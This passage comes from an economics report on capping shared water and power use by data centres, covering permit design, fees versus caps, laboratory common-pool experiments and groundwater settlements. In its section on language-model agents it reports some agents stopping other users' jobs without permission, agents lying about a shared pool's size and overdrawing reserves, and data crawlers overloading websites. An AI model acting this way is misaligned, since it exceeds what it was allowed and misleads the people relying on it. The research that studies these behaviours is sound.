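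Benchmarking rewards efficiency instead of past use. The authority sets an allowance per unit of output, for example one litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and multiplies it by what each firm produces. A firm that uses less per unit than the benchmark has permits left over. But a firm that doubles its computing also doubles its allowance, so benchmarking keeps total use within a fixed budget only if the authority scales down everyone's allowance.

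### Auctions and tradable permits

In an auction, the authority needs to know only how much water it has to sell, because it learns from the bids what users will pay. At a price of p, A wants 12 − p units, B wants (12 − p)/2 and C wants 6 − p. Together they want 24 − 2.5p units, so at a price of 4.8 they want exactly the 12 units available. Once the water is sold at that price, moving it from one user to another cannot raise the total value.

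Free quotas lead to the same final use if their holders can sell or lease them, which makes them tradable permits. Under certain conditions, the final use of permits does not depend on who received them first, a result that Hahn and Stavins call the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. Who profits still depends on the initial allocation. This table shows each user's gain, which is the value of the water it ends up with, minus what it pays for permits or plus what it earns by selling them.

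| Starting point | A | B | C | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 25.9 | 13.0 | 0.7 | 57.6 |
| Equal free permits | 45.1 | 32.2 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Grandfathered permits | 54.7 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 0 |
| All permits to A | 83.5 | 13.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

An auction raises 57.6 for the public, more than half of the total value. Free permits leave that money with their holders. With equal free permits, C ends up with 19.9, more than the 18 it would get from unlimited free water, because it sells most of its quota to A. A small user may therefore have good reason to support a cap.

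"Value" here means willingness to pay, so a well-funded AI company could outbid a town or a university without putting the water to better use in any wider sense. Auctions can also discourage investment. Costello and Grainger cite a fisheries model in which firms that have trouble borrowing invest less if they must pay for their quotas.

Trade has costs, such as lawyers, negotiation and the approval of transfers. These costs matter less if the first allocation is close to the final one. In the example, 4.8 units have to change hands if A starts with everything, 3.2 if permits are divided equally and 1.8 if they are grandfathered. In Blumberg's simulations, a market that started from prior appropriation had to move almost twice as much water as one that started from equal shares.

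### A fee with no cap

An authority can also charge a fee for each unit and let users take as much as they like. A fee of 4.8 gives the same result as the auction, but the authority can work out that fee only if it knows what water is worth to the users. If each unit is worth 3 more to A than the authority thought, A takes 10.2 units at that fee instead of 7.2, and total use reaches 15. With a cap and trade, use would stay at 12 and the price would rise to 6.

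In principle, the fee should equal the harm that one more unit does to others. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, point out that this harm is usually hard to measure. They suggest that the authority choose an acceptable total and use the fee to reach it. The authority may have to adjust the fee several times, and by then companies may already have built their cooling systems.

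Users also tend to oppose fees, with good reason. Feinerman (1988), in *Groundwater Management*, calculated how different rules would affect four groups of farmers in Kern County. In this model, the right fee is $15.49 per acre-foot. The table shows each group's gain or loss compared with no regulation, in present-value dollars per acre.

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
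| Fee, agency keeps the money | −384 | −202 | −254 | −395 |
| Fee, money returned per acre of land | 43 | 225 | 174 | 33 |
| Tradable quotas, equal per acre | 44 | 226 | 170 | 33 |
| Tradable quotas, by past pumping | 125 | 70 | 92 | 102 |

All four groups lose if the agency keeps the money, even though the fee makes pumping efficient. Without regulation, the farmers' profits would shrink over about 80 years as the water table fell. The fee reduces their profits to that final level straight away.

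Returning fee revenue to farmers per acre gives almost the same result as giving them equal tradable quotas per acre, so the choice between a fee and a cap matters less to them than who receives the money or the permits. Groups 1 and 4 use more water per acre and do better with quotas based on past pumping, while groups 2 and 3 prefer equal quotas per acre. Feinerman expects long negotiations and thinks that without them the most likely outcome is no management.

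### Prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a fee works better than a fixed quantity. An authority that knew everything could get the same result with either, and choosing the right level takes the same information for both. The results differ when the authority is wrong about users' costs, because a fee fixes what users pay for another unit and lets total use vary, while a cap does the reverse.

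Weitzman's formula, in simplified notation, is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

A water authority may not know exactly how much it costs users to save water. As users save more, the cost of saving another unit rises and the benefit of saving another unit falls. A fee works better on average than a fixed cap if the cost rises faster than the benefit falls, and the cap works better if the benefit falls faster.

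In the example with three users, c is 0.4. Suppose the authority's estimate of what a unit is worth to the users is typically wrong by 1, so σ² is 1. With a fee, total use then misses the target by 2.5 units, above or below. The fee is better by 0.94 on average if the harm from overuse grows gently (b = 0.1), but the cap is better by 5 on average if it grows steeply (b = 2).

At a sharp threshold, such as the most a treatment plant can deliver in a day, b is very large. Weitzman compares such cases to a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price per flight would leave the number uncertain and too few would be a disaster. A firm cap therefore suits peak-day water and grid capacity. A fee may suit a large aquifer better, because one year of extra pumping changes the water table only slightly and the authority can correct the fee later.

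Hot weather strengthens the case for a cap. Weitzman shows that a fixed quantity gains an advantage over a constant fee if saving is most costly to users when it is most valuable to everyone else. On the hottest afternoons, data centres need the most cooling and the system has the least to spare. A constant fee would let them take more at those times.

The choice between a fee and a cap matters less if users can hardly change how much they take. A data centre that has only evaporative cooling can't save much water at short notice without switching off servers, so it will use about the same amount under either. Over several years, it can install another cooling system, so a fee has more effect. An authority can also combine the two by charging a moderate fee up to a threshold and a very high one beyond it.

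### What a permit counts

A cap can limit withdrawal, consumption or peak use, and capping one may do little to limit the others. Suppose a town sells a data centre the right to withdraw one million gallons a day. By Han and colleagues' estimates, the town consumed about an eighth of that water and returned the rest, while the data centre will consume three-quarters. Total withdrawal stays the same, but consumption rises sixfold, leaving less water for people downstream. If the permit limited consumption instead, the same sale would let the data centre withdraw only about 170,000 gallons a day.

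An annual cap on either measure does not limit use on the hottest days. A site allowed 365 million gallons a year could take 3 million a day on 60 hot days and about 0.6 million a day for the rest of the year. If treatment capacity is scarce, the permit should limit use on the peak day. An aquifer needs an annual limit on consumption, and a town that draws on a small aquifer through a small treatment plant may need both limits.

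### Fixed volumes or shares

In a dry year, permits for fixed volumes add up to more than the source can supply. If the budget in the example falls from 12 units to 9, three permits for 4 units each can't all be met in full. Shares adjust automatically, so a third of the total now means 3 units each, worth 72 altogether. If fixed volumes are instead filled in order of seniority, the most junior user gets 1 unit. The total value is then 77.5 if that user is C, 67 if it is B and 59.5 if it is A. Shares produce more value on average, although seniority can produce more if the senior users happen to value the water most.

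A share of the available water is less useful to a data centre that would have to shut down some of its servers if it received only three-quarters of its cooling water. The data centre could buy more water in dry years if permits are tradable, or keep a second cooling system. It would then pay for its own reliability instead of having other users' supply cut.

### Unused permits and market power

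Some water laws cancel unused rights. This discourages speculators, but it also penalises saving water, since a data centre that switched to closed-loop cooling could lose its quota. Tradable permits weaken the incentive to waste water because holders could sell what they don't use at the market price. Deposits and construction deadlines are more precise tools against projects that exist only on paper. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that special tariffs and other measures against speculative requests for power are spreading.

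Letting holders save unused permits works for an aquifer, where most of the unused water stays in the ground. It would be dangerous for a power grid or a treatment plant, because holders could overload the system by using permits saved on cool days on a hot one.

Permit markets work less well if one firm is large enough to move the price. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published as a journal article in 1984) models one dominant firm among many small ones. A dominant buyer keeps the price down by buying too few permits, and a dominant seller keeps it up by selling too few. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) explains that this distortion disappears only if the dominant firm starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. The authority would have to know that number, although a market should make such information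 unnecessary.

Suppose A behaves this way in the auction, while B and C take the price as given. A asks for 5.1 units instead of 7.2, and the price falls from 4.8 to 3.4. Total value drops only from 97.2 to 93.7, but the public's revenue falls from 57.6 to 41.1. If A instead receives all 12 permits free, it sells 3.4 units rather than 4.8, and total value is 95.6, still far more than the 72 if A held all the permits and trade were banned.

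Real markets can be quite concentrated. Montero reports that four firms received 43 per cent of the permits in the American sulphur market for 1995 to 1999. Hahn's model fails when nearly all the firms in a market are large, because it leaves out direct bargaining between them. Montero discusses a model of such markets by Malueg and Yates (2009), in which firms still trade less than they should, but the shortfall shrinks as the number of firms grows.

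AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have another reason to buy permits, which is to keep them from rivals. In the example, A could shut C out by taking 9 units and pushing the price to 6. This would leave A about 12 worse off than buying 7.2 units at 4.8, so A would gain overall only if C's absence earned it more than that from its own customers. A use-it-or-lose-it rule wouldn't prevent this, since A would use all 9 units. Limiting each firm to 60 per cent of the total would stop A from taking 9 units while still letting it buy the 7.2 units of the efficient outcome.

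### Trades between places, and uncapped sources

A trade can do harm if it moves use to a place where each unit taken causes more damage. Groundwater pumping does most of its damage locally, as Edwards and Guilfoos stress. If ten farms spread across a basin sell their permits to one data centre, total pumping stays the same but it all happens in one spot. The authority can ban transfers into sensitive areas or set an exchange rate, so that a buyer there needs, say, two permits for each unit pumped. Both options require good data on how damage varies by location and reduce the number of possible trades.

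Users can also turn to a source outside the cap. Suppose A can buy water from a neighbouring, uncapped system at 3 per unit. The permit price then can't rise above 3, and A uses 9 units in total. At that price B takes 4.5 of the capped units and C takes 3, which leaves 4.5 for A. A buys its other 4.5 from the neighbouring system. Recorded use within the cap is still 12, but true use is 16.5. A data centre might drill its own well, or move to dry cooling, which shifts the strain to the grid.

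Companies can also move away. Bornstein and Bedi object that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity would encourage companies to relocate. The tax would cost a site that draws 50 MW all year about $23 million. Many carbon markets give out free permits to limit such moves. Free permits do little to keep a firm from leaving if it can sell them afterwards, so the authority may have to tie them to continued operation.

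### Meters, penalties and who sets the cap

A cap works only if the expected fine for exceeding it is higher than the price of a permit. If permits sell for 4.8 and inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must be more than 19.2 per unit. If a shortage pushes the permit price to 6, the fine must be more than 24. If the fine stays fixed, companies that value the resource highly will treat the fine as a fee and take what they want, and the cap will no longer protect the threshold. For peak capacity, the ability to restrict the flow is safer than a fine.

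Inspecting equipment is sometimes cheaper than measuring use. Weitzman's example is pollution seeping from open-pit mines, which is almost impossible to measure, although an inspector can easily check whether a mine has installed the right technology. An inspector could check data centres for closed-loop cooling in the same way, but a rule requiring it limits only each site's water use. Total use can still grow as companies build more sites.

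How strict a cap is depends partly on who sets it. Weitzman notes that an executive agency setting prices can adjust them faster than a legislature can change quantities, but may also give in more easily to special interests. Users who set their own limit know the resource well but have little reason to consider the harm to outsiders. Feinerman warns that if they decide by majority vote, a small gain for most of them could mean heavy losses for the rest.

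Several authorities may also share one source. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) models pollution control and finds that each jurisdiction does best by choosing between a fee and a cap according to its own costs and benefits. Harm across the border doesn't affect that choice. Two counties above the same aquifer could each set a limit that is sensible for that county and together allow too much pumping.

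Lowering a cap later is difficult. Blumberg notes that water rights in many river basins in the western United States already exceed the available water, and holders who have invested in reliance on those rights will expect compensation if they lose them. An authority can avoid some of this difficulty by issuing permits as shares of a total that it reviews on fixed dates, or by making permits expire. Shorter permits give companies less security, so the term has to be long enough for a company to recover the cost of its cooling plant.

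## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

Economic theory predicts how much users will take from a shared resource if each acts only in its own interest. Researchers can test this prediction in a laboratory, where they set the value of each unit and can change one rule at a time.

### Eight people and a shared account

In 1990 James Walker, Roy Gardner and Elinor Ostrom turned Gordon's fishery into a game, described in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002). Eight people each received 10 tokens per round, or 25 in another version. They could put each token into a private account with a fixed return, or into a shared account where the return on every token fell as the group put in more. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1999) compares this to choosing between factory wages and harvesting from a common resource. Participants could not talk to each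 other. Each earned $15 to $25 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes, depending on their results.

A participant with e tokens who puts x of them into the shared account earns

w(e − x) + (x/X)F(X)

Here w is the private return on a token, X is the group's total in the shared account, and F(X) is what that account pays out. The rent is F(X) − wX. It peaks when the group puts in 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72, so the group earns a fraction X(72 − X)/36² of the maximum rent. In the Nash equilibrium each person puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group earns just under 40 per cent of the maximum rent.

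Real groups did slightly worse, earning 34 per cent on average with 10 tokens each and 21 per cent with 25. The average total came close to the equilibrium, at least in later rounds, but in many sessions nobody played the equilibrium strategy. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, use rose and fell in pulses. People put in so much that the shared account lost money, pulled back until it paid well, and then put in too much again.

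The larger allowance let a few people do much more damage, although in theory it should not matter, since the equilibrium is 8 tokens each in both versions. Three people who put in all 25 of their tokens can wipe out the group's rent, while with 10 tokens each it takes at least eight people putting in nearly all of theirs. A large AI developer, which can quickly build a site that uses all of a town's spare water, is more like a participant with 25 tokens than one with 10.

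### Talk, fines and votes

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports later sessions in which participants could talk, fine each other, or do both. Groups that could talk usually worked out which total paid best and agreed how to divide it. Nobody enforced these agreements, and each person then chose in private. When fines were allowed, participants saw what each person had put in, identified only by a computer number, and could pay a fee to fine someone else. The table gives the average share of the possible rent that groups earned.

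| Rule | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each | 25 tokens each, minus fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 34% | 21% | |
| One discussion | | 55% | |
| Discussion before every round | 99% | 73% | |
| Fines without talk | | 37% | 9% |
| Fines and one discussion | | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote for fines | | 93% | 90% |

Here, promises that nobody could enforce more than tripled the group's earnings, although game theorists call such promises "cheap talk" and expect them to change nothing. A single discussion helped less, and EconPort reports that its effect faded after a couple of rounds. Groups with 25 tokens broke their agreements more often after one discussion (25 per cent of the time) than when they could talk before every round (13 per cent).

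Fines without talk were worse than no fines. People took less from the shared account, but the cost of fining each other outweighed the gain. Even with one discussion, groups under imposed fines earned 67 per cent, less than the 73 per cent earned by groups that talked before every round. Fines clearly helped only in groups that had voted for them, where people broke the agreement 4 per cent of the time. Because these groups chose to have fines, some of their success may come from having more cooperative members.

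Talking does more than inform people of the best strategy for the group. In 1995 Robert Moir simply told participants which strategy would earn the group the most, and this changed their behaviour for only one round. Ostrom concludes that people also need to make promises, see that others mostly keep them, and complain when somebody doesn't. For the same reason, a utility probably couldn't get data centres to limit their use just by publishing its spare capacity.

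The 99 per cent figure comes from the easy version of the game, in which players had small allowances. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) notes that most later studies also used small allowances. It puts the result of repeated discussion with large allowances at about 60 per cent rather than 73.

### Harder conditions

In the basic game, the shared account starts afresh every round. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, added a risk that heavy use would destroy it permanently, but this threat was not enough to make people hold back. In the version where the equilibrium carried a large risk, every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. Another version had an equilibrium that carried no risk and paid nearly the maximum, but groups did not settle there.

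Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues moved to experiments with a resource that changes while people use it. Participants steered figures around a screen in real time to collect tokens. Arizona State University announced the result under the headline *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), which agrees with the table above.

Agreements get much weaker when some users stay outside them. In *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, Schmitt, Swope and Walker let six of eight participants talk to each other, while the other two decided alone how much to take. The outsiders took more when the six held back. Members of the talking group also cheated more, since they could blame the outsiders for any excess, and some groups struggled to agree on anything.

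With the payoffs of the original game, restraint by the six can achieve little. If they hold to 4.5 tokens each, their share of the best total, the two outsiders do best with 15 each. Each of the six then earns only about 5 per cent more than with no agreement, while each outsider earns three and a half times as much as with no agreement. An agreement among the largest data-centre companies could fail in this way if a few others in the same basin did not sign it.

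Users also differ in size and power. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people were led to take more by differences between participants and by uncertainty about the size of the resource. In 2011 James Cox, Ostrom and Walker gave one participant the role of a "boss", who sees what the others have taken before choosing, or of a "king", who may also take everything that is left. Such differences in authority can change how much a group earns, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026).

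*Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons* (Ambec, Garapin and colleagues, 2009) reports another experiment, which compared three regulations aimed at the same total use: a fee combined with a subsidy, tradable quotas, and fixed quotas. All three reduced use equally on average, but use varied more under the fee, as Weitzman's theory would suggest. The fee was better than tradable quotas at selecting the most efficient users, although in theory trade should do that equally well. In theory, the regulations should also not have hurt any user, but in the experiment none of them made every user better off.

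Most participants in experiments like these are students, which is a reason to doubt that the results apply to other people. Researchers have since replicated the core results with villagers in remote parts of Colombia, many of whom have experience with shared resources.

### A fishery for AI agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses an AI language model to choose and carry out actions. Such agents increasingly draw on shared computing budgets for their users, and engineers are studying them as assistants in power-grid control rooms. AI software has already overused shared resources on a small scale. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention that programs collecting training data overloaded some small code-hosting websites by downloading too aggressively.

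Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built the best-known test, GovSim, in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains its fishing version, which lasts up to 12 months. Each month, the agents choose their catches at the same time and then discuss them freely. The fish left in the lake double by the next month, up to a limit of 100 units. From a full lake, five agents can therefore take 10 units each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 units grow back only to 50, and the same catch the next month empties the lake.

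Most groups failed the test in 2024. Newer models do better but are far from reliable. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) simulated a similar lake with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs, but at least one agent starved in eight of those 29 runs.

### A shared reserve of electricity

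Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used electricity instead of fish as the shared resource. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) played households that have spare power by day and need more at night. Each household had its own battery, could cut part of its demand, and could add to or draw from a shared reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

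The reserve refills fastest when it is about half full and more slowly when it is nearly empty, so draining it also reduces future supply. The reserve stayed healthy with all three models as long as the agents' combined demand was no higher than the fastest possible refill. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the agents requested an average of 21 per cent more than the reserve could replace over the first 12 rounds, about what they would request if each simply tried to cover its own shortfall. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level where it refills fastest, and the same agents later went short.

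The researchers compared the agents' behaviour with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a social planner chooses everyone's use to get the most value for the group. In the second, called open access, each user looks after only itself. If service in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as service now, the reserve survives in both calculations, so four selfish users who planned ahead would have preserved it. The agents looked more like open-access users who care much less about the future.

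The agents failed even by the standard of their own interests, unlike the herders in Hardin's pasture, where self-interest alone is enough to cause the damage. But the agents did not see the ratio of demand to refill, whereas the benchmark calculations use the exact rules of the reserve. Some of their apparent impatience could therefore be ignorance, which better information might correct.

### Agents that write their own laws

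Rehm let the five agents in the fishery propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents what it would do. A proposal became law if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive, so the group needed 35. Rehm did five runs of each rule with each of the eight models, so each row below covers 40 runs per rule.

| Fishery | Nobody starves, no laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
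|---|---|---|
| Plenty: up to 50 units a round | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Tight: supply averages exactly 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Too little: supply falls to 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Laws seem to help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is not strong. Rehm ran six comparisons of this kind, and once the result is corrected for all six, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.21).

In the poorest fishery, 28 units can feed only four agents. The agents often proposed to expel someone, then voted against it. Across all the fisheries, limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time, while expulsion laws passed 1.6 per cent of the time when a test run showed which agent would be expelled. Rehm then put one such law to the vote again in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the test run showed who would be expelled straight away, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would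 happen only in a later crisis. If town councils behave similarly, they will find it easier to agree on who loses water in a drought before it begins than during it.

The votes explain only part of the failure. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every expulsion law passed, but only 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation. A starting treasury of 100 units raised the number to 11, since it could cover the full shortfall of 7 units a round for 12 rounds, or 84 units. Ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. When the agents were allowed to reason at greater length, 11 groups also avoided starvation, all by reducing their membership.

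### Leaders and kings

An elected leader may help a group even without the power to enforce a plan. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. In each cycle, four candidates with different characters, from altruistic to competitive, wrote a plan for the fishery and the other agents voted. Each agent still chose its own catch. Groups with elected leaders lasted 129 per cent longer and earned 55 per cent more than groups with no leader. The agents mostly voted for candidates who favoured the group's total.

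The leader was also told exactly how much each agent caught and could report it to the others, truthfully or not. Some of the gain may therefore come from monitoring rather than leadership. A water authority could get that part of the benefit by publishing meter readings.

Groups were less likely to sustain a shared pool when they had a leader who could help themselves to it. Borah adapted the game of bosses and kings for groups of four agents, with a pool that doubles each round up to a limit. The main results cover six models, including GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs each. Among equals, 27 of the 30 groups kept the pool going for 12 rounds. With a boss, this fell to 14, and with a king, to 7. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, it fell to 4.

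A boss could take no more than anybody else, so the right to choose last was enough to cause much of the damage. With a single powerful user, the outcome depends heavily on how that user behaves, and the models behaved very differently. As king, GPT-4o survived every round in all five runs, while GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what was left and ended the game after one round.

### Groups of up to 256

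Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups by asking models for strategies instead of individual moves. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies, either selfish or for the good of the group, and then wrote them as programs. They produced 9,216 programs for three games, one of them about a common-pool resource. The researchers drew groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs and played 200 games of 20 rounds for each mixture of selfish and cooperative programs.

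In the resource game, a restrained agent takes half its equal share of the stock each round, and an intensive one takes the full share. Starting from a full stock, one intensive agent in a group of four lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent. In a group of 64, the drop is only 0.8 per cent. The agent doubles its own catch in both cases, so the incentive to take more grows with the size of the group, as in the fishery model.

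The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied the models and attitudes that earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. These agents could not talk, recognise each other or punish anyone, and people also do badly under those conditions.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Dividing a resource can go wrong even if nobody can exceed the total. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves all users, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models as a percentage of the best possible score.

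| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One each, able to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software tests | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic's calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

The computing budget most closely resembles the problem of AI developers sharing chips. Between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. In one case, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens (here, the pieces of text that a language model processes) from a budget of 100 million. The software prevented the agents from exceeding the budget. Teams lost value when they spent tokens on jobs they never finished, when they started late, or when they did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent of the agents took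 some action, compared with only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 4 and 7 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because budget moved to more important work. A market in permits could also move the budget, but the user who gave it up would be paid.

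Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own solved much of the problem. The lead was told to rank jobs by value and direct the other agents, and teams of four and eight then scored higher than the coordinator. This suggests that someone has to be responsible for the total. But the coordinator and the lead had an easier task than a real water authority, because the scripted users described their needs honestly. Ranking would be much harder with developers who ask for several times the power they need.

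### When agents leave capacity unused

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, which can leave part of a resource idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could process six jobs a round and one that could process two. When a report showed how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents chose the larger server. The ten it turned away then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. After three rounds they had finished 14 jobs, although the servers could have finished all 16 in two. All 12 groups in this test, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did exactly the same thing.

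Human groups also alternated between overuse and underuse, but they did not move in step like this. Giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread the requests out for two of the models. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related remedy for groups that cannot communicate. Each agent works out a division of labour from the situation and its own role, instead of predicting what the others will do. In GovSim this raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

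Rival AI companies might use similar software to decide when to run their computers. If a grid operator told them all at once that power was cheap at 2 a.m., they could create a new peak then. Giving each company a separate time slot would avoid this.

### How people and agents compare

Talk helps people in almost every version of the game, but its effect on agents varies. In *Worse Together*, messages raised Opus 5's score on the computing budget from 7 to 30 per cent. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81 per cent against 70), though they could still leave notes on patients' files. Some failures were technical. When agents arranged a group order or booking, the agent that placed it had almost always been sent the key request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working text in time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed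 cases with a rule that agents must read their messages before they commit. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun.

People who could not talk to each other fined one another too much, while Rehm's agents hardly ever agreed to expel anyone. A fine is much milder than expulsion, so these results do not show that agents are more lenient than people. People and agents were more alike in how they responded to rules in general. Groups of people did best with fines they had voted for, and agents' own laws seemed to help as long as there was enough of the resource for everyone.

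Larger groups did worse in the experiments with agents, as theory predicts. The laboratory work with people provides less evidence on group size, because the main experiments all had eight participants. Ostrom lists the effect of group size among the field's unsolved puzzles. The results for agents may soon be out of date, since many of these studies used small, cheap models that are much less capable than the best ones now available.

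### Companies with billions at stake

Participants in the experiments with people risked about $20, and the language-model agents had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a company could lose billions if it had too little power or water. Higher stakes might tempt companies more to break an agreement, but companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, and they may deal with each other for decades.

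Players in these games also cannot change the rules unless the experimenter lets them. But a company can hire lawyers to challenge its quota, lobby for a higher cap, or threaten to build elsewhere. A regulator may give in, or may lack the meters to see who is taking too much. Competition law could also make it risky for rivals to meet and agree on how much each will use, although this kind of discussion helped people most in the experiments.

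In most of these games, a player benefits from another's shortage only by having more of the resource left to use. An AI developer could also win customers from a rival that runs short. Agreements that work between strangers in a laboratory might therefore not last between competing firms.

American oil fields offer some evidence on how companies behave. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found in 1984 that firms pumping from the same underground pool cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them. Groups of 10 to 12 cooperated only when state law forced them to, and the hundreds of firms in the East Texas fields did not cooperate at all.

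## What happened when aquifers and river basins were capped

Cities and farms that share an aquifer have much the same problem as companies pumping from one oil pool, and some of them have capped how much they take. Researchers can't observe the same basin with and without a cap over the same period, so they usually compare farms under the cap with similar farms just outside the capped area. For the oldest schemes, there is only a historical record, with no such comparison.

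### Los Angeles and Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes three groundwater basins under greater Los Angeles. California law gave pumpers a reason to take as much as they could, because a court might later base their rights on past use. They took about 29,400 acre-feet a year from the Raymond Basin, under Pasadena. Its safe yield, the amount they could take every year without draining the basin, was 21,900 acre-feet.

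Pasadena, the largest pumper, sued the others in 1937. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and once the pumpers had figures from a neutral source, all but one agreed to cut back by the same proportion. The court made the agreement binding in 1944.

The West Basin, on the coast, had about 500 pumpers, and seawater was entering their wells. Their court case lasted from 1945 to 1961. The judgment lets them take about 64,000 acre-feet a year, roughly twice the natural yield. Public agencies make up the difference by adding water from other sources to the aquifer, and a charge on pumping helps pay for it. A cap above the natural yield can therefore work if somebody pays to replace the extra water. Pumpers in the neighbouring Central Basin copied the arrangement in only about three years.

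In each basin, a court-appointed watermaster publishes how much every pumper took that year, which makes cheating hard to hide. From these basins and from much older pastures, forests and irrigation systems, Ostrom drew eight design principles that lasting arrangements tend to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users who gain more also contribute more.
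3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow if a user breaks the rules again.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, with rules at each level.

Ostrom also examined failures, including one in the Mojave Desert, where the regional water agency began trying to divide up the groundwater in 1966 and gave up ten years later.

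### A groundwater market in the Mojave

The Mojave gets less than two inches of rain a year, but farmers there grow alfalfa and pistachios with water from one of California's largest aquifers. The water table fell 30 feet between 1964 and 1990, and a new lawsuit began in 1990. Three-quarters of the users reached an agreement in 1993, and in 1996 the court approved an agreement that covered nearly all of them.

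Each user received a permanent share of the total pumping allowed, in proportion to their pumping from 1986 to 1990. The total shrinks over time to stabilise the water level. Users can lease or sell their rights, but only within the same part of the basin.

Ayres, Meng and Plantinga (2019), in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, measured the cap's effect by comparing land values on either side of its boundary, which follows old survey lines and the edge of the river's drainage area. The aquifer extends beyond the boundary, and landowners there can still pump freely. Soil and groundwater should be much the same on both sides, so a jump in land values at the boundary probably comes from the rules. Farmland just inside was worth 220 per cent more than farmland just outside.

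Water flows under the boundary, so if the cap keeps the water table higher, nearby land on both sides gains, and this comparison leaves out that benefit. But the gap at the boundary is not typical of the whole basin. Ayres and colleagues estimate that the market raised the total value of farmland by 40 per cent, or $350 million, and that the gain including the benefit to cities was between $422 million and $481 million. Setting up the system cost $40 million.

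Some of this gain has little to do with saving water. Trade accounts for up to 39 per cent of it by a rough calculation, and land values rose most in the south, where farmers can sell to growing cities. The settlement also gave cities' rights the same rank as farmers' rights. Before that, cities could take only what farms left over. Land inside the boundary may also have been worth more than land outside it to begin with. In data from the late 1970s, the estimated gap was already 37 per cent of its later size, although it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ayres and colleagues suggest that buyers may have expected a market even then.

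Still, the gain is much larger than the near-zero figure that Gisser and Sanchez calculated for the Pecos basin. Their model included only farmers, with no cities as buyers.

Farm revenue in the Mojave fell after 1996. This does not hurt a landowner who has sold water to a city for a good price, but it may well hurt farm workers and local suppliers. Landowners just outside the boundary also drilled more wells once the restrictions began, which suggests that they were pumping some of the water saved inside it.

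### Kansas irrigators who limited themselves

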